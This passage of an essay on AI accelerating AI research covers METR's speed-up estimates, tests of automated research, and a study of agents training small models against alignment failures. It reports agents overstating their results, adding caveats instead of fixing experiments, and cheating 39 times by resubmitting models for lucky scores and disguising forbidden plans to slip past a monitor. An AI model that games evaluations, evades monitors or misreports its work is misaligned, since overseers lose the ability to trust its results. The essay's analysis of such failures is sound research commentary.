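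METR tried to measure the effect on progress instead. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR thinks that AI sped up progress mainly by assisting people, and that it could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already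 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the improvement. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, assumes a simple formula:

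pace of better methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If pace grows with the square root of labour, tripling the pace without extra compute for experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. The square root is an assumption, and a different one would give a quite different answer. But under any formula of this type, extra labour speeds up a group less if it lacks the compute to test its ideas.

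### Two tests of automated research

None of this shows whether AI can invent new methods. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested that by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results aren't evidence that they could have invented it, but the results do suggest that putting a known idea into practice can be hard too.

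Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions that no program could score. They took the central questions of two conference submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model built for tables of data could detect that new data differ from its training data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

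The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People patched one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

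The agents mostly failed through bad judgement. In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of making the needed changes to the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

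Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers, but the papers were bad enough that this probably didn't affect the verdicts. Models have improved since. In November, however, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

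### Whether engineering and ideas come apart

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues came up with ideas as well as doing the engineering. Both groups of authors said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents were bad at deciding what would count as evidence, whether a disappointing result meant a bad idea or a bad test, and when to start again.

Good engineers need that judgement as much as scientists do. When Vincenti's wing had more drag than the theory predicted, his group spent a month finding out why. An agent that gave up after the first disappointing run would have learned only that the design didn't work.

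Agents do best when they have a clear target and can measure their progress towards it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the new models doesn't mention this.

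A target isn't enough if known methods don't lead to it. In Epoch AI's October test, the agents had a target but didn't come close to reaching it. They could refine existing methods but couldn't find the one that went beyond them, which fits the working definitions of engineering and new ideas fairly well. The test is weak evidence of a permanent limit, since Epoch AI tried only four models on a single method.

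The agents' judgement is also improving. In an internal experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. In 2025, some academics told interviewers that automation would run into conceptual obstacles. They haven't yet been proved wrong, because the few decisions people still make may matter most.

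### Agents as safety researchers

The personas question is a safety question, and two of the researchers who posed it work at the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.8 failed at it. The same model did much better for Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, who gave it safety problems that software could score. (They come from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley.)

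The study covered ten failures: agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting loopholes in a goal, and hiding uncertainty. Agents had to reduce one failure at a time by training a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

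For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the agents shared their results and code on a forum before trying again. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model.

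The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the results together, a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, exam questions or following instructions.

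The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents didn't know about, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because when agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

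Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas in total for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, which also means that luck inflated their scores a little, while the people couldn't see results and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both reduced the failure and passed the capability check, which is unsurprising for untested proposals. A fairer test of human guidance was to give it to the agents. In 30 further runs, agents started from one of the human ideas and did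 about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

The agents mostly adapted published methods. Of their methods for reducing excessive agreement with users, 98% trained the model on its own better answers. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly Stanford's DPO. An AI judge rated the winning methods for these two failures as only slightly more novel than the human ideas. This work is engineering by the working definition, and it was enough to make small models noticeably safer.

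Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to real development. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to fix ten of the model's failures. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. But the audit covered only those ten failures, so the resulting model might have been much worse in other ways.

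Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating 39 times in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might succeed.

The main limit is that agents can only work on a failure that somebody already knows about and has a test for. Some of the most worrying failures may be too new or too rare for that, or may appear only when a model has worked alone for days. In that last case, each experiment would take days instead of half an hour, and safety research could fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement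 learning on other tasks, a kind of test that alignment midtraining had largely failed at OpenAI.

### Who gains from cheap engineering

Small groups can easily afford this kind of research. An agent cost Chen and colleagues about $4 an hour, so five cost about $960 for 48 hours. The 150 half-hour training runs take 75 chip-hours, or about $190 at $2.50 an hour. Excluding the cost of scoring the models, the total is about $1,150 per failure, slightly less than the $1,200 one person would earn for eight hours at the study's rate. An academic with four suitable chips could finish the training in less than a day, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. The shortage of engineers that held back safety organisations in 2021 is much less of an obstacle to work like this. However, only Anthropic could run the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

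The companies can also run far more agents than grant-funded researchers can. At $4 an hour per agent, 1% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 would pay for more than 11,000 agents working around the clock for that quarter, and Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers do. A grant of £450,000, the estimated average for the UK's Alignment Project, would pay for about 17 agents for a year, with nothing left for experiments or salaries. Public computers don't make up the difference, because they can't run closed models.

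Cotra's formula shows how automation could widen the companies' lead even if it speeds everyone up. Suppose a company has 20 times as many safety researchers as a university group and 2,000 times as much compute. By the formula, it makes √(20 × 2,000) = 200 times as much progress. If both instead rely on agents for labour and spend the same share of their compute on them, the company's advantage in labour rises from 20-fold to 2,000-fold. It then makes 2,000 times as much progress as the university group.

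This may exaggerate the effect, since Cotra proposed the formula for capability research, and many safety questions don't need much compute. It is also unclear whether thousands of agents would find much that five would miss. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tended to converge on one type of method for each failure. But in a single run without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. If that result holds up, agents do learn something from one another.

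The companies' second advantage is that their staff can use a new model for months before outsiders get it, and sometimes the companies restrict it after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Early access matters a lot if each generation is much better at research than the one before. It matters less if an older model is good enough, and Claude Sonnet 5 got most of the way to Anthropic's own result with a model slightly stronger than itself.

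Outsiders who rely on rented agents also become more dependent on the companies they study. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment from AI companies but relies on the use of models they have given it, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A university could suddenly lose the agents that do its engineering if a company raised its prices or closed the account. It can avoid this by running open models as agents, though these are some months behind the companies' models.

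Automation also makes human review and good tests scarcer, and companies don't monopolise either. The Decoder reports that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. Someone also has to decide which failures matter and build good tests for them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people do this, then let agents search for promising methods and refine what the agents find. Universities and nonprofits are well suited to building tests. For example, HarmBench, which many researchers use to measure how well models resist harmful requests, came largely from academics and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

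It makes sense to keep some of those tests outside the companies, because a high score is weak evidence that a model is safe once the company's agents have worked for weeks to raise its score on every public test. An outside institute can keep a test secret from the company and its agents, as Chen and colleagues did with their own agents. It can also use a different company's model to check the agents' work. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three.

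### Evidence that would decide the question

A company could measure how much early access to models and large numbers of agents help its research by repeating Chen and colleagues' study with different agents. It would give the same ten failures to its best unreleased model, its best public model and an open model, and run 5, 50 and 500 copies of each. If five copies of the open model needed only a few more days to get the same result as 500 copies of the unreleased model, neither advantage would matter much for this kind of research. If 500 copies of the unreleased model found methods that the others never found, companies would have a much larger advantage than they had when people did the engineering.

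Researchers would need to repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues with the same method and more safety questions, because agents may improve at judgement much later than at problems with a score. If unreleased models started to write papers that the original authors would accept while public models still failed, only the companies with those models could automate open-ended safety research until they released them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, but they can use only models that companies give them access to.

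The safety methods that developers adopt would provide slower but more realistic evidence. Someone could trace where the methods in each new frontier model came from, as Barnett did for pretraining methods. If the share from outsiders rose over the next few years, AI agents would probably be helping outsiders more than they were helping the companies, even though the companies have more agents. Researchers can't do this now, because developers disclose too little about their safety training.

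Companies would also have to publish how much of their agents' time goes to safety. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute goes to safety doesn't separate agents from other uses. A company that could run thousands of agents but assigned only a few to safety would have little advantage over a university that assigned all of its agents to safety.
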